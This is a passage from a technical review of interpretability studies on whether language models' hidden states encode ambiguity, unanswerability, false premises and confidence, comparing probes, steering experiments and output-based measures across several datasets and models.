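Zhang and colleagues also tested whether altering the hidden states would change the models' replies. They took 100 ambiguous questions on which a model had abstained and 100 clear questions, and found the main direction along which the averaged hidden states varied. They then steered each model along this direction on 500 ambiguous questions it had answered directly. In some runs they changed every coordinate, and in others only the selected ones or the 100 with the largest probe weights. The table shows how often the steered models abstained.

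| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, selected coordinates | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| AmbigQA, top 100 | 38.4% | 58.2% | 28.8% |
| AmbigQA, all coordinates | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| SituatedQA, selected coordinates | 23.8% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| SituatedQA, top 100 | 35.4% | 74.0% | 17.6% |
| SituatedQA, all coordinates | 73.6% | 93.2% | 56.8% |

Steering Llama's three coordinates had more than half the effect of steering along the whole direction. In Mistral and Gemma, steering the single coordinate had only a fifth to a third of the full effect, although that coordinate detected ambiguity almost as accurately as the full hidden state. Steering Llama's three coordinates on SituatedQA with the direction from AmbigQA made Llama abstain on about 50% of the questions, the same as with SituatedQA's own direction.

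Steering the selected coordinates can influence whether a model abstains, and the effect is more than random disturbance. In Mistral on AmbigQA, steering them toward abstention turned 18.0% of direct answers into abstentions but changed only 5.4% of existing abstentions. Steering them the other way turned 17% to 56% of abstentions into direct answers, depending on the model and dataset.

That influence doesn't show that the coordinates represent ambiguity. The direction comes from comparing ambiguous examples that led to abstention with clear ones, so it could represent abstention alone. Steering the models on clear questions would help test this. If the models declined those just as often, the direction would be a general push towards abstaining, like the one Lavi and colleagues found when they made models decline questions whose answers were in the passage. Zhang and colleagues ran their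 probe on clear questions, but reported neither steering on them nor a comparison with random coordinates.

Massive activations make that comparison especially important. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these activations to zero in Mistral-7B-v0.3, a later version of the model that Sun and colleagues studied. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose to 26 million from about 5. Replacing the activations with their average did no harm. Zhang and colleagues' edits were evidently much milder, since the models still wrote sensible replies, but even a mild change to a coordinate with massive activations could alter a reply for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

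The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 judged the replies, and its instructions included "I do not have real-time information" as an example of acceptable abstention. Gemma gave nearly that reply when asked who the current prime minister of Iraq was, but the question has one ordinary reading and the reply is about out-of-date knowledge. When asked for the most viewed video on YouTube, the steered Llama replied that it could not search for a specific video. Only Mistral's published example comes close to recognising ambiguity. When asked who had won the most men's world cups, Mistral replied that the answer depended on the context, but it did not mention that several sports have a world cup. Counting only replies in which the model names the readings or asks the user to choose would be a much better test of whether it had detected more than one reading.

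### A score that falls for both vague instructions and unanswerable questions

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) used one score for both ambiguous prompts and unanswerable questions in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*. They call a prompt ambiguous if its instruction is vague, irrelevant or missing, which is different from a question having two readings. Each question came with a passage, and the score measures how much the passage helps the model predict the words of the question.

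At every layer, they convert the hidden states into probabilities for the next token, using the model's own output step. They then calculate how many bits each token of the question costs on average. A token with a probability of one in eight costs three bits. The score compares the cost with and without the passage and adds up the differences:

score = sum over layers of (bits per token without the passage − bits per token with it)

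If the passage lowers the number of bits from 6 to 5 at one layer and raises it from 4 to 4.5 at another, those two layers together contribute 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Kim and colleagues include every layer because the passage's effect rises and falls through the network, so any single layer can be misleading. The method needs no labelled examples.

The tests covered Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. On three sets of passage-based questions, the score separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than several measures based on the models' output. On SQuAD, it was 74.8% accurate without an instruction, against 51.8% for a last-layer probe like that of Slobodkin and colleagues. The equivalent first-layer probe was only 26.1% accurate, far below chance, so something may be wrong with that comparison.

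The score also changed with the instruction. On QuAC, a set of questions from conversations about a passage, the score was between −4 and −5 with no instruction and slightly above zero when the prompt asked whether the question was answerable. The table gives averages over 100 QuAC examples for four of the instructions.

| Instruction | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Is this question answerable? | 0.322 | 0.321 |
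| Can you give the correct answer? | 0.180 | 0.117 |
| Did your family like cappuccino? | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| Do you like your answer? | 0.161 | −0.023 |

The score doesn't distinguish between the two problems. An average of about 0.16 could come from answerable questions with one odd instruction or unanswerable questions with another. Removing the instruction lowers the score by more than 4. Answerability changes it by less than 0.2 under any instruction in the table, and by almost nothing under the instruction that is directly about answerability. Kim and colleagues tested the score separately for each problem, but did not test whether it could be used to identify which problem a prompt had.

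The score may reflect how well the model is performing in general. With the instruction "Are you certain about the answer?", the score depended much more on whether the reply was right than on whether the question had an answer. It averaged 0.47 when the model correctly answered an answerable question and 0.51 when the model correctly declined an unanswerable one, and it was close to zero for wrong replies to either kind of question.

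In *Where do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?*, Park and Kim trained a classifier on the signal from one intermediate layer to detect inputs that could have several correct answers.

### Asking for the missing detail

Detecting ambiguity is most useful if it leads the model to ask a good question. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, studied a related problem. A "student" model paused while solving a mathematics problem and asked a "teacher" a question. In most experiments, the teacher was the same model. A probe used the student's hidden states, taken before and after it wrote the question but before the teacher replied, to predict how often the student would reach the right answer.

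The probe's predictions were fairly good. Their Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, was 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest, whereas always predicting 50% would score 0.25 on yes-or-no outcomes. But using the probe to decide when to ask helped little. Asking was as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one.

That result may be too pessimistic for ambiguous questions. The mathematics problems were complete, and the teacher usually knew no more than the student. A user who asks about *Casino Royale* knows which film they mean, so their answer to a clarifying question would give the model new information.

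Zhang and colleagues' results can't show whether an ambiguity signal makes a model more likely to ask for clarification than to decline, because their judge counted both as acceptable abstention. The results also can't show whether the signal marks the missing detail, because averaging over the tokens discards the signal's position. The researchers name a token-by-token analysis as a next step. Another test could compare "Who was the president in 1989?", which lacks a country, with "Who was the president of France?", which lacks a date. If the model represents which detail is missing, a probe should tell such questions apart even when their length and topic match, and steering towards the missing-date signal should make the model ask for a date.

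## Whether these signals are the same as confidence in the answer

A probe that separates answerable from unanswerable questions may instead be detecting how confident the model is in the answer it is about to give. That confidence might also be lower when a passage lacks the fact, when a name is unfamiliar or when a question has two readings. If so, the signals that researchers have reported separately for answerability, entity familiarity and ambiguity could all be the same signal of low confidence.

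If this explanation is right, the probabilities that a model gives to the words of its answer should identify unanswerable questions about as well as its hidden states do. Answerable questions that the model gets wrong should also look much like unanswerable ones inside the model, because it has no good answer to either.

### Asking a model whether it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, defined two measures of a model's confidence that later studies still use. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer it wrote is true or false. *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any proposed answer.

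"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. It sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, added an output to the model, and trained the whole model to predict the share of those answers that were correct. On new trivia questions, P(IK) from a model with 52 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.86 for separating questions the model usually got right from the rest. Without further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on a story-completion task.

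P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained the answer. It was 18% for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. This happened even though the model had been trained to predict P(IK) only on questions without accompanying text. P(IK) therefore reflected both what the model had learned and what the prompt supplied, as the single-signal explanation predicts. But this is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the P(IK) training may have combined signals that were previously separate.

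P(IK) is low both for obscure questions and for questions with no answer, so a low value doesn't show why the model will fail. To distinguish confidence from answerability, a researcher needs to include both kinds of question in the same experiment.

### Right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner ran such an experiment with five chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner gave most of them 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware and told them to answer in a few words. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so Wagner could compare correctly answered, wrongly answered and unanswerable questions.

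Wagner measured output confidence in two ways. One was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The other was the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

entropy = −sum of p × ln(p) over the possible tokens

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and 1.39 when it divides its probability evenly among four. Wagner fitted logistic regression to these two measures, and separately to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for each property.

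| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from output confidence | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Correctness, from hidden state | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Answerability, from output confidence | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Answerability, from hidden state | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Output confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, except in the largest model, but it predicted poorly whether the question had an answer. The hidden state identified unanswerable questions almost perfectly in every model, and in the three larger models it also predicted correctness well.

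The group averages for Gemma 2 2B show how the two scores differ. Each score is standardised so that the two can be compared.

| | Output confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly answered | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrongly answered | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Correctly and wrongly answered questions differ by 1.00 in confidence but only 0.04 in answerability. Wrongly answered and unanswerable questions have about the same confidence but differ by 1.76 in answerability. If the answerability probe were measuring low confidence, the wrongly answered questions would have scored close to the unanswerable ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

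The probe's training could have produced this result, because its labels put right and wrong answers in the same class. Wagner therefore fitted a new direction to correctly answered and unanswerable questions only. This direction separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. A direction for confidence could also have done well on the training set, since the models were more confident when they were right, but it would have placed the wrongly answered questions near the unanswerable ones.

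In the larger models, this direction seems to track confidence to some extent as well as answerability, though five models are too few to establish a trend. On a scale where 0 is the average for unanswerable questions and 1 is the average for correctly answered ones, wrongly answered questions were at 0.85 in Gemma 2 2B, and the figure fell with each increase in model size, to 0.71 in Qwen2.5-14B. The direction's AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

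### How much of the gap comes from the questions and the scoring

A topic detector would also produce the L, because SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, while factual questions that a model gets wrong are worded much like those it gets right. The classifier that used only the words of each question, and reached 0.87, would presumably also have grouped the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones. Leaving wrong answers out of the training set does not prevent this.

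Confidence measured from a model's output is also ambiguous, because a model can be confident that it can't answer. Kazei found that refusals by Qwen3-1.7B were fluent, assertive and high-confidence. If a model replies "nobody knows" to a SelfAware question, Wagner's measure may record a confident answer, which would make unanswerable questions harder to distinguish by confidence.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares first-token entropy with a probe trained to predict whether any of six replies would be correct. When the comparison included abstentions, the probe's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.37 higher than entropy's, which was near or below chance in two of the three models. Entropy was better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. The two measures therefore capture different things, but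 part of entropy's weakness may come from how abstentions are scored.

Wagner's output readout was also a weak baseline, because it used only two numbers, while the hidden state has thousands. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a much stronger baseline in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using the wording of the prompt and reply, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was only 0.002 to 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, but the baseline was already close to perfect there. Their task was to detect wrong answers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SelfAware. But a detector that could use phrases such as "nobody knows" would probably do far better on SelfAware than Wagner's two numbers did.

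Wagner obtained a version of P(IK) without training by asking models "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and measuring the probability of "yes". This probability's AUROC for answerability on SelfAware was 0.88 in Gemma and 0.81 in Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 in the Qwen models. Gemma gave "yes" an average probability of 0.77 on answerable questions, although it got 28% of them right. Its reply seems to depend more on whether a question has an answer than on whether Gemma can supply it.

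CREPE, the set of forum questions, removes most of the topic cue. Wagner used 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models for detecting false assumptions.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output confidence, fitted readout | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK), by asking | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
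| Words of the question only | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe fitted to SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden-state probe fitted to CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-in-means direction from CREPE | 0.74–0.78 |

Most of the near-perfect score on SelfAware therefore came from features of that dataset. The remaining signal is moderate. The probe scores 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone, and neither output confidence nor direct questioning matches the probe. The probe fitted to SelfAware does almost as well as the one fitted to CREPE, which suggests that the two datasets share part of the signal.

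However, CREPE can't be used to reproduce the L, because its questions call for long answers that a program can't easily mark as right or wrong, so there is no group of wrongly answered questions. The comparison that counts most against the single-signal explanation is therefore possible only on the dataset with the strong topic cue. SQuAD 2.0 would allow a better test, because its unanswerable questions resemble its answerable ones and its short answers are easy to mark.

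### Invented countries and obscure ones

The evidence on unfamiliar names depends on whether the name is invented. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about well-known countries and invented ones. Output confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90, so a signal of unfamiliarity could be a signal of low confidence when the name is invented.

The probe fitted to SelfAware scored 0.76 on the same questions, and a probe fitted to the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The unanswerable questions in the two sets share no vocabulary or genre, so topic can't easily explain the transfer. Low confidence might explain some of it, given how well it works on the invented countries. Wagner ran this test on only one model.

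Questions about obscure but real countries gave a different result. Wagner built matched groups of examples about capitals, official languages and currencies. Each group had a well-known country with the right answer, the same country with a wrong answer of the right type, and a country the model was unlikely to know about, such as Comoros. The internal detector was a set of 16 SAE latents for Gemma and a linear probe for Qwen. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the obscure countries.

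| | Internal detector | Output uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, capitals | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, languages | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, currencies | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, capitals | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, languages | 0.87 | 0.45 |

Here the output gave almost no useful information. Wagner attributes the result for invented countries to the model becoming less certain when it recognises a name as fictional. An obscure real name apparently doesn't have that effect, which is more dangerous because the model then gives a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

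This result is weaker because Wagner labelled countries as known or unknown by their prominence, without checking what each model knew. The internal detectors may therefore respond to fame, and output confidence may look worse than it is if a model knows some of the "unknown" capitals. Population doesn't explain the result, since the internal score for capitals was still 0.96 in 30 groups matched for population. Another of the examples, Nauru, has no official capital, so asking for its capital tests answerability as much as familiarity.

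### Using the signal to decide when to question a premise

If hidden states contain information about false premises that the output lacks, that information should help a model respond better. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE, none of them used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, Llama contested none of the false premises. Wagner then added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, either to every question or only to the roughly 35% that the probe scored as most suspect.

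| Instruction added to | False premises contested | Sound questions contested |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 74% | 57% |
| A random 35% or so | 26% | 20% |
| The 35% or so chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% |

When the instruction was always present, Llama invented objections to sound questions, for example that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, contesting 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions. With the probe, it contested 41% of false premises and 16% of sound questions.

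Wagner describes the probe as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but the gain for Llama is smaller. About a quarter of CREPE's questions have a false premise. At that rate, the probe would raise the share of Llama's challenges that target an actual false premise from 30% to 50%. The corrections were also often poor. When every question carried the instruction, an automatic check confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises.

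The trial still shows that the probe's information is useful in practice. Llama's output confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 on CREPE, so choosing questions by confidence would presumably have done little better than choosing at random.

Wagner also combined the two scores on SelfAware, letting a model's answer through only if both its confidence and its answerability score were high enough. The aim was to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to let through at most half of the wrong answers. Llama had only 16 correct answers in the test set. Under these limits, requiring both scores to be high kept 12 of them (75%), while using confidence alone kept 5 (31%). A fitted combination of the two scores kept 13 (81%).

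### Whether confidence is itself a single signal

Hidden states also contain an estimate of whether the coming answer will be right, which is a stronger candidate than output probabilities for what the answerability probes detect. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found this estimate in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters by reading hidden states after the question and before the first word of the answer. The direction they found in the hidden states using trivia questions also predicted whether models would answer other sets of factual questions correctly. Ferrando and colleagues' latents that predict coming errors are further evidence of such an estimate.

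Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, argue that models have several internal estimates of whether their answer will be correct. They took 16 datasets, including trivia, school science, mathematics and programming, and fitted a separate probe on each to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Most probes did better than chance on their own dataset, but many fell to near chance on the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the probes' directions were close to perpendicular to one another. Probes transferred well mainly within two groups of datasets, the mathematics problems and the fact-lookup questions.

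Cohen and colleagues labelled answers only as "correct" or "incorrect", with no unanswerable class, and the directions still differed from one dataset to the next. This agrees with Wagner that no single score captures everything a model is unsure about, but it also makes Wagner's conclusion harder to interpret. A difference between an answerability direction and one confidence direction is weak evidence that answerability is a distinct signal. Similarly, a low cosine between the directions for ambiguity and unfamiliarity is weak evidence that those two signals are distinct.

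There may be fewer separate signals than these differences suggest, though. Some of the difference between the directions may be noise, which could be checked by splitting each dataset in half and comparing the directions from the two halves. The transfer scores are accuracies measured with the threshold from the original dataset, so a shift in scale between datasets could make a signal seem missing when it is present. This happened when Lavi and colleagues applied their SQuAD direction to MuSiQue.

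How well probes transfer between datasets also depends on training and model family. They transferred better in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the base version. Kazei found that a correctness probe on the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to a different dataset. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the advantage largely disappeared. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other two models describe no such training.

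Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for the same kind of separation in SAE latents. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and measured uncertainty by the entropy over the four answer letters. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. Two comparisons then sorted the latents:

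- Latents more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones are uncertainty latents. Llama had 700.
- Latents more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones are incorrectness latents. Llama had 255.
- A further 102 in Llama passed both tests, and Patel and colleagues call them confounded.

Removing a latent, by setting it to zero while the model ran, showed whether the model's output depended on it. Removing a single uncertainty latent in Llama's last layer cut accuracy by 10 percentage points, while removing an incorrectness latent usually changed nothing. Removing 55 of the confounded latents together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Removing random latents had almost no effect.

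In that last result, the model became far more confident but barely more accurate. Patel and colleagues present this as an improvement in output quality, but it is better evidence for their other claim, that confidence can change a lot while correctness hardly changes.

The evidence for the incorrectness latents is weaker. When the researchers split questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness latents were still classified that way. The researchers tested thousands of latents without correcting for the number of tests, and the incorrectness latents predicted wrong answers little better than chance. Many may be false positives, which would also explain why removing them had no effect.

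The study supports Wagner's distinction between confidence and correctness, but it does not test answerability because every MMLU question has an answer. Output entropy predicted correctness slightly better than the latents did, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.79 for three confounded latents. In Wagner's three larger models, by contrast, the hidden state predicted correctness better than the output did.

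Studies that use the word "answerable" can differ in this way. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a model can answer a question before the model generates any answer. Its method is to ask the model whether it can answer accurately, convert the model's hidden states at many layers and tokens into probabilities of "yes", and average these with the most weight on the last layer and token. The method needs no training and took 0.3 seconds per mathematics problem, compared with about 10 to 180 seconds for methods that generate answers.

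Chen and colleagues call a question answerable if the model gets it right, and their trivia, science and mathematics questions all have definite answers. Wagner cites their work as separating correctness from answerability, but in Wagner's terms it separates correctly answered questions from wrongly answered ones. It does so only modestly, with an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67 across three models. Chen and colleagues also treat ambiguity as negligible in their data, so their results don't show whether a question with two readings lowers a model's confidence.

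Both studies asked Llama 3.1 8B nearly the same yes-or-no question. In Wagner's test, the probability of "yes" separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81. In the other study, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of only 0.56. This fits the idea that Llama's "yes" depends mainly on whether a question has an answer, though SelfAware's topic cue probably raised the 0.81. Qwen2.5-14B scored about the same on both, with 0.59 for answerability and 0.61 for correctness.

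### Whether low confidence makes a model decline

Even if answerability has its own signal, a model might decline to answer only when its confidence falls. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Steering the model from the low-confidence to the high-confidence extreme reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%.

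This is the best evidence for the single-signal explanation, but it is weakened by how the researchers built the direction. They contrasted trials by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The direction therefore includes the preference for abstaining, so steering along it should change how often the model abstains even if the single-signal explanation is wrong. A cleaner test would be to steer with a direction taken only from right and wrong answers and check whether the model still declines to say who wrote *Starlight Reverie*.

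*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found one direction in Gemma 4 31B that tracked the confidence the model states in words and another that tracked the probability of its answer. Steering towards low confidence along the part of the first direction that was perpendicular to the second made the model abstain more. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

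Answer probability is only one meaning of "confidence", and Wagner's results count most strongly against equating that one with these signals. A more general estimate of whether the model can answer, closer to P(IK), could still account for part of what the answerability probes detect. On CREPE, however, asking the models for that estimate directly never gave an AUROC above 0.66, and the hidden state did better in every model.

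## Whether a detector trained on one kind of unanswerable question recognises another

Even if models represent answerability separately from other properties, they could have a different signal for each reason a question is unanswerable. Kamiński and colleagues tested this in six open chat models with 8 to 31 billion parameters by training probes on one kind of unanswerable question and testing them on another.

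### Three grounds, six datasets

They used two datasets for each ground.

| Ground | Dataset | Example of an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity missing from a mathematics problem | SUM | Someone erases one of a set of consecutive integers. The problem gives the average of the rest, but not where the set starts, and asks which number is gone. |
| | UMWP | Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric. How many do they have in total? |
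| Fact missing from a passage | SQuAD 2.0 | What was a 1937 treaty called? The passage mentions the treaty but doesn't name it. |
| | MuSiQue | A question that needs several paragraphs, one of which the researchers have replaced with a similar one that lacks the fact. |
| Something nobody knows | SelfAware | "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" |
| | KUQ | "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" |

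UMWP and SelfAware each mix more kinds of unanswerable question than the table suggests. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) classes only 32% of UMWP's unanswerable problems as lacking key information. Another 49% give key information vaguely, as when Jack receives "some" emails in the morning, and 11% describe impossible situations, such as triangles with no height. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that a tenth of the unanswerable questions in a sample from SelfAware were mathematical problems with too many variables.

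Kamiński and colleagues took about 600 questions from each dataset, half of them answerable, and fitted logistic regression probes to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. That state comes before anything the model writes, so unlike Liu and colleagues' probe, these probes can't pick up a remark in the model's reasoning that a value is missing. The researchers kept each probe's weights and coordinate scaling fixed when they tested it on a new dataset, so the new datasets could influence only the choice of layer. For each model, they used the same layer for every dataset, the one where probes did best, on average, on their own data.

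### Transfer within and across grounds

The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to the original four datasets changed the best layer in three of the models.

| Probe fitted and tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same dataset (average over datasets) | 0.94–0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP, in either direction | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
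| Mathematics and SQuAD, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |
| Fitted on SelfAware, tested on SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable on the same ground, in every model and in both directions. When the grounds differed, results ranged from excellent to worse than guessing. The last row is the most striking, because the SelfAware probes had an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware itself.

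An AUROC of 0.17 means that the probe ranks most pairs of questions backwards, so its direction is related to answerability in the new dataset but points the wrong way. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a more extreme case in probes that separate true statements from false ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences, but its AUROC was near zero on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, a probe fitted in the same way worked on both. The early-layer probes apparently captured a mixture of truth and the presence of "not", and a researcher who probed only those layers would have concluded that the model has no general signal for truth.

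Before the first transfer run, Kamiński and colleagues set a rule for interpreting their results. They would call the signals dissociated if the average AUROC for detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. On the original four datasets, four of the six models met the rule, all because of the 0.20 drop, though two were borderline. All six met it when the researchers chose a separate layer for each training dataset, using only that dataset.

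This rule averages over every pair of datasets, including the two mathematics sets, so it can't show which grounds for unanswerability are separate. The researchers therefore looked more closely at the questions that nobody can answer, where transfer to SUM was weakest.

### Why the separation remains unresolved

The first problem is that wording alone can reveal which questions are unanswerable in some datasets. Kamiński and colleagues ran a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in a question, with more weight on rarer words. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, but trailed the probes by 0.44 to 0.72 on the mathematics and passage datasets.

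The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware come from different sources. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to look like the answerable ones about the same paragraph, and required each paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer. Yin and colleagues took SelfAware's unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and its answerable ones from three existing sets of factual questions. A detector can therefore score well on SelfAware by recognising the style of a Quora question.

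KUQ was meant to be an independent check, but it has the same fault as SelfAware. Crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions, while its answerable ones came from the same three sources that SelfAware used (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023, *Knowledge of Knowledge*). The word-count classifier transferred between the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91, so good transfer between them is little evidence about the model.

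Kamiński and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of wording from the hidden states. They fitted a linear map that predicts each hidden state from the words in the question, and subtracted the prediction. For example, if questions containing "future" lie 3 units higher on some coordinate, the map predicts those 3 units and the subtraction removes them. New probes trained on the remainder can use only what the map did not predict from the words.

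After the removal, the new SelfAware probes still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own dataset. But they also transferred better to mathematics than the earlier probes, whereas a separate signal for unknowable questions should transfer worse. The table compares the probes before and after the removal.

| | SelfAware to SUM, before | SelfAware to SUM, after | Between SelfAware and KUQ, after | SelfAware to SUM and UMWP, after |
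|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Transfer to SUM rose in every model, and in three it exceeded 0.65, the limit the researchers had set for dissociation. The original probes probably relied heavily on wording that is irrelevant in a mathematics problem.

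The last two columns give the fairest comparison. If unknowable questions had a signal of their own, SelfAware probes should do clearly better on KUQ than on mathematics. They do so only in Granite, while the gap is 0.02 in three models and reversed in both Gemma models. The subtraction is an imperfect control. A linear map can miss more complex effects of wording, and can remove part of a real signal if unknowable questions tend to use particular words.

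The angles between directions were no more decisive. Kamiński and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each ground and measured the angle between the direction for unknowable questions and the plane containing the mathematics and passage directions. In all six models, this angle was 5 to 16 degrees larger than the angle between the mathematics and passage directions, which means that unknowable questions stand further apart than the other two grounds do from each other.

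They repeated the measurement after *whitening* the hidden states, which rescales the coordinates so that the data vary equally in every direction. This prevents a few directions with very large variation from dominating the angles. After whitening, the gap ranged from −2.4 to +1.4 degrees and was not clearly positive in any model.

Similarity after whitening probably predicts transfer better than the ordinary cosine does. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure to compare truth probes, one that discounts directions along which the data hardly vary. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

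A gap near zero is what one would expect if all three directions were equally far apart, so it doesn't mean that they coincide. If each pair has a cosine of 0.1, any two directions are 84.3 degrees apart, but the third is only 82.3 degrees from the plane of the other two, because that plane contains a direction closer to it than either of them. The gap would then be −2 degrees, about what three of the models show. The whitened result therefore counts against unknowable questions being a special case, but not against each ground having its own signal.

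The choice of layer and dataset also changed the conclusion. Probes trained on KUQ scored above 0.65 on SUM in three models when the layer was chosen using four datasets, but in only one model when it was chosen using six. Replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue as the passage dataset reversed the gap in unwhitened angles in both Gemma models.

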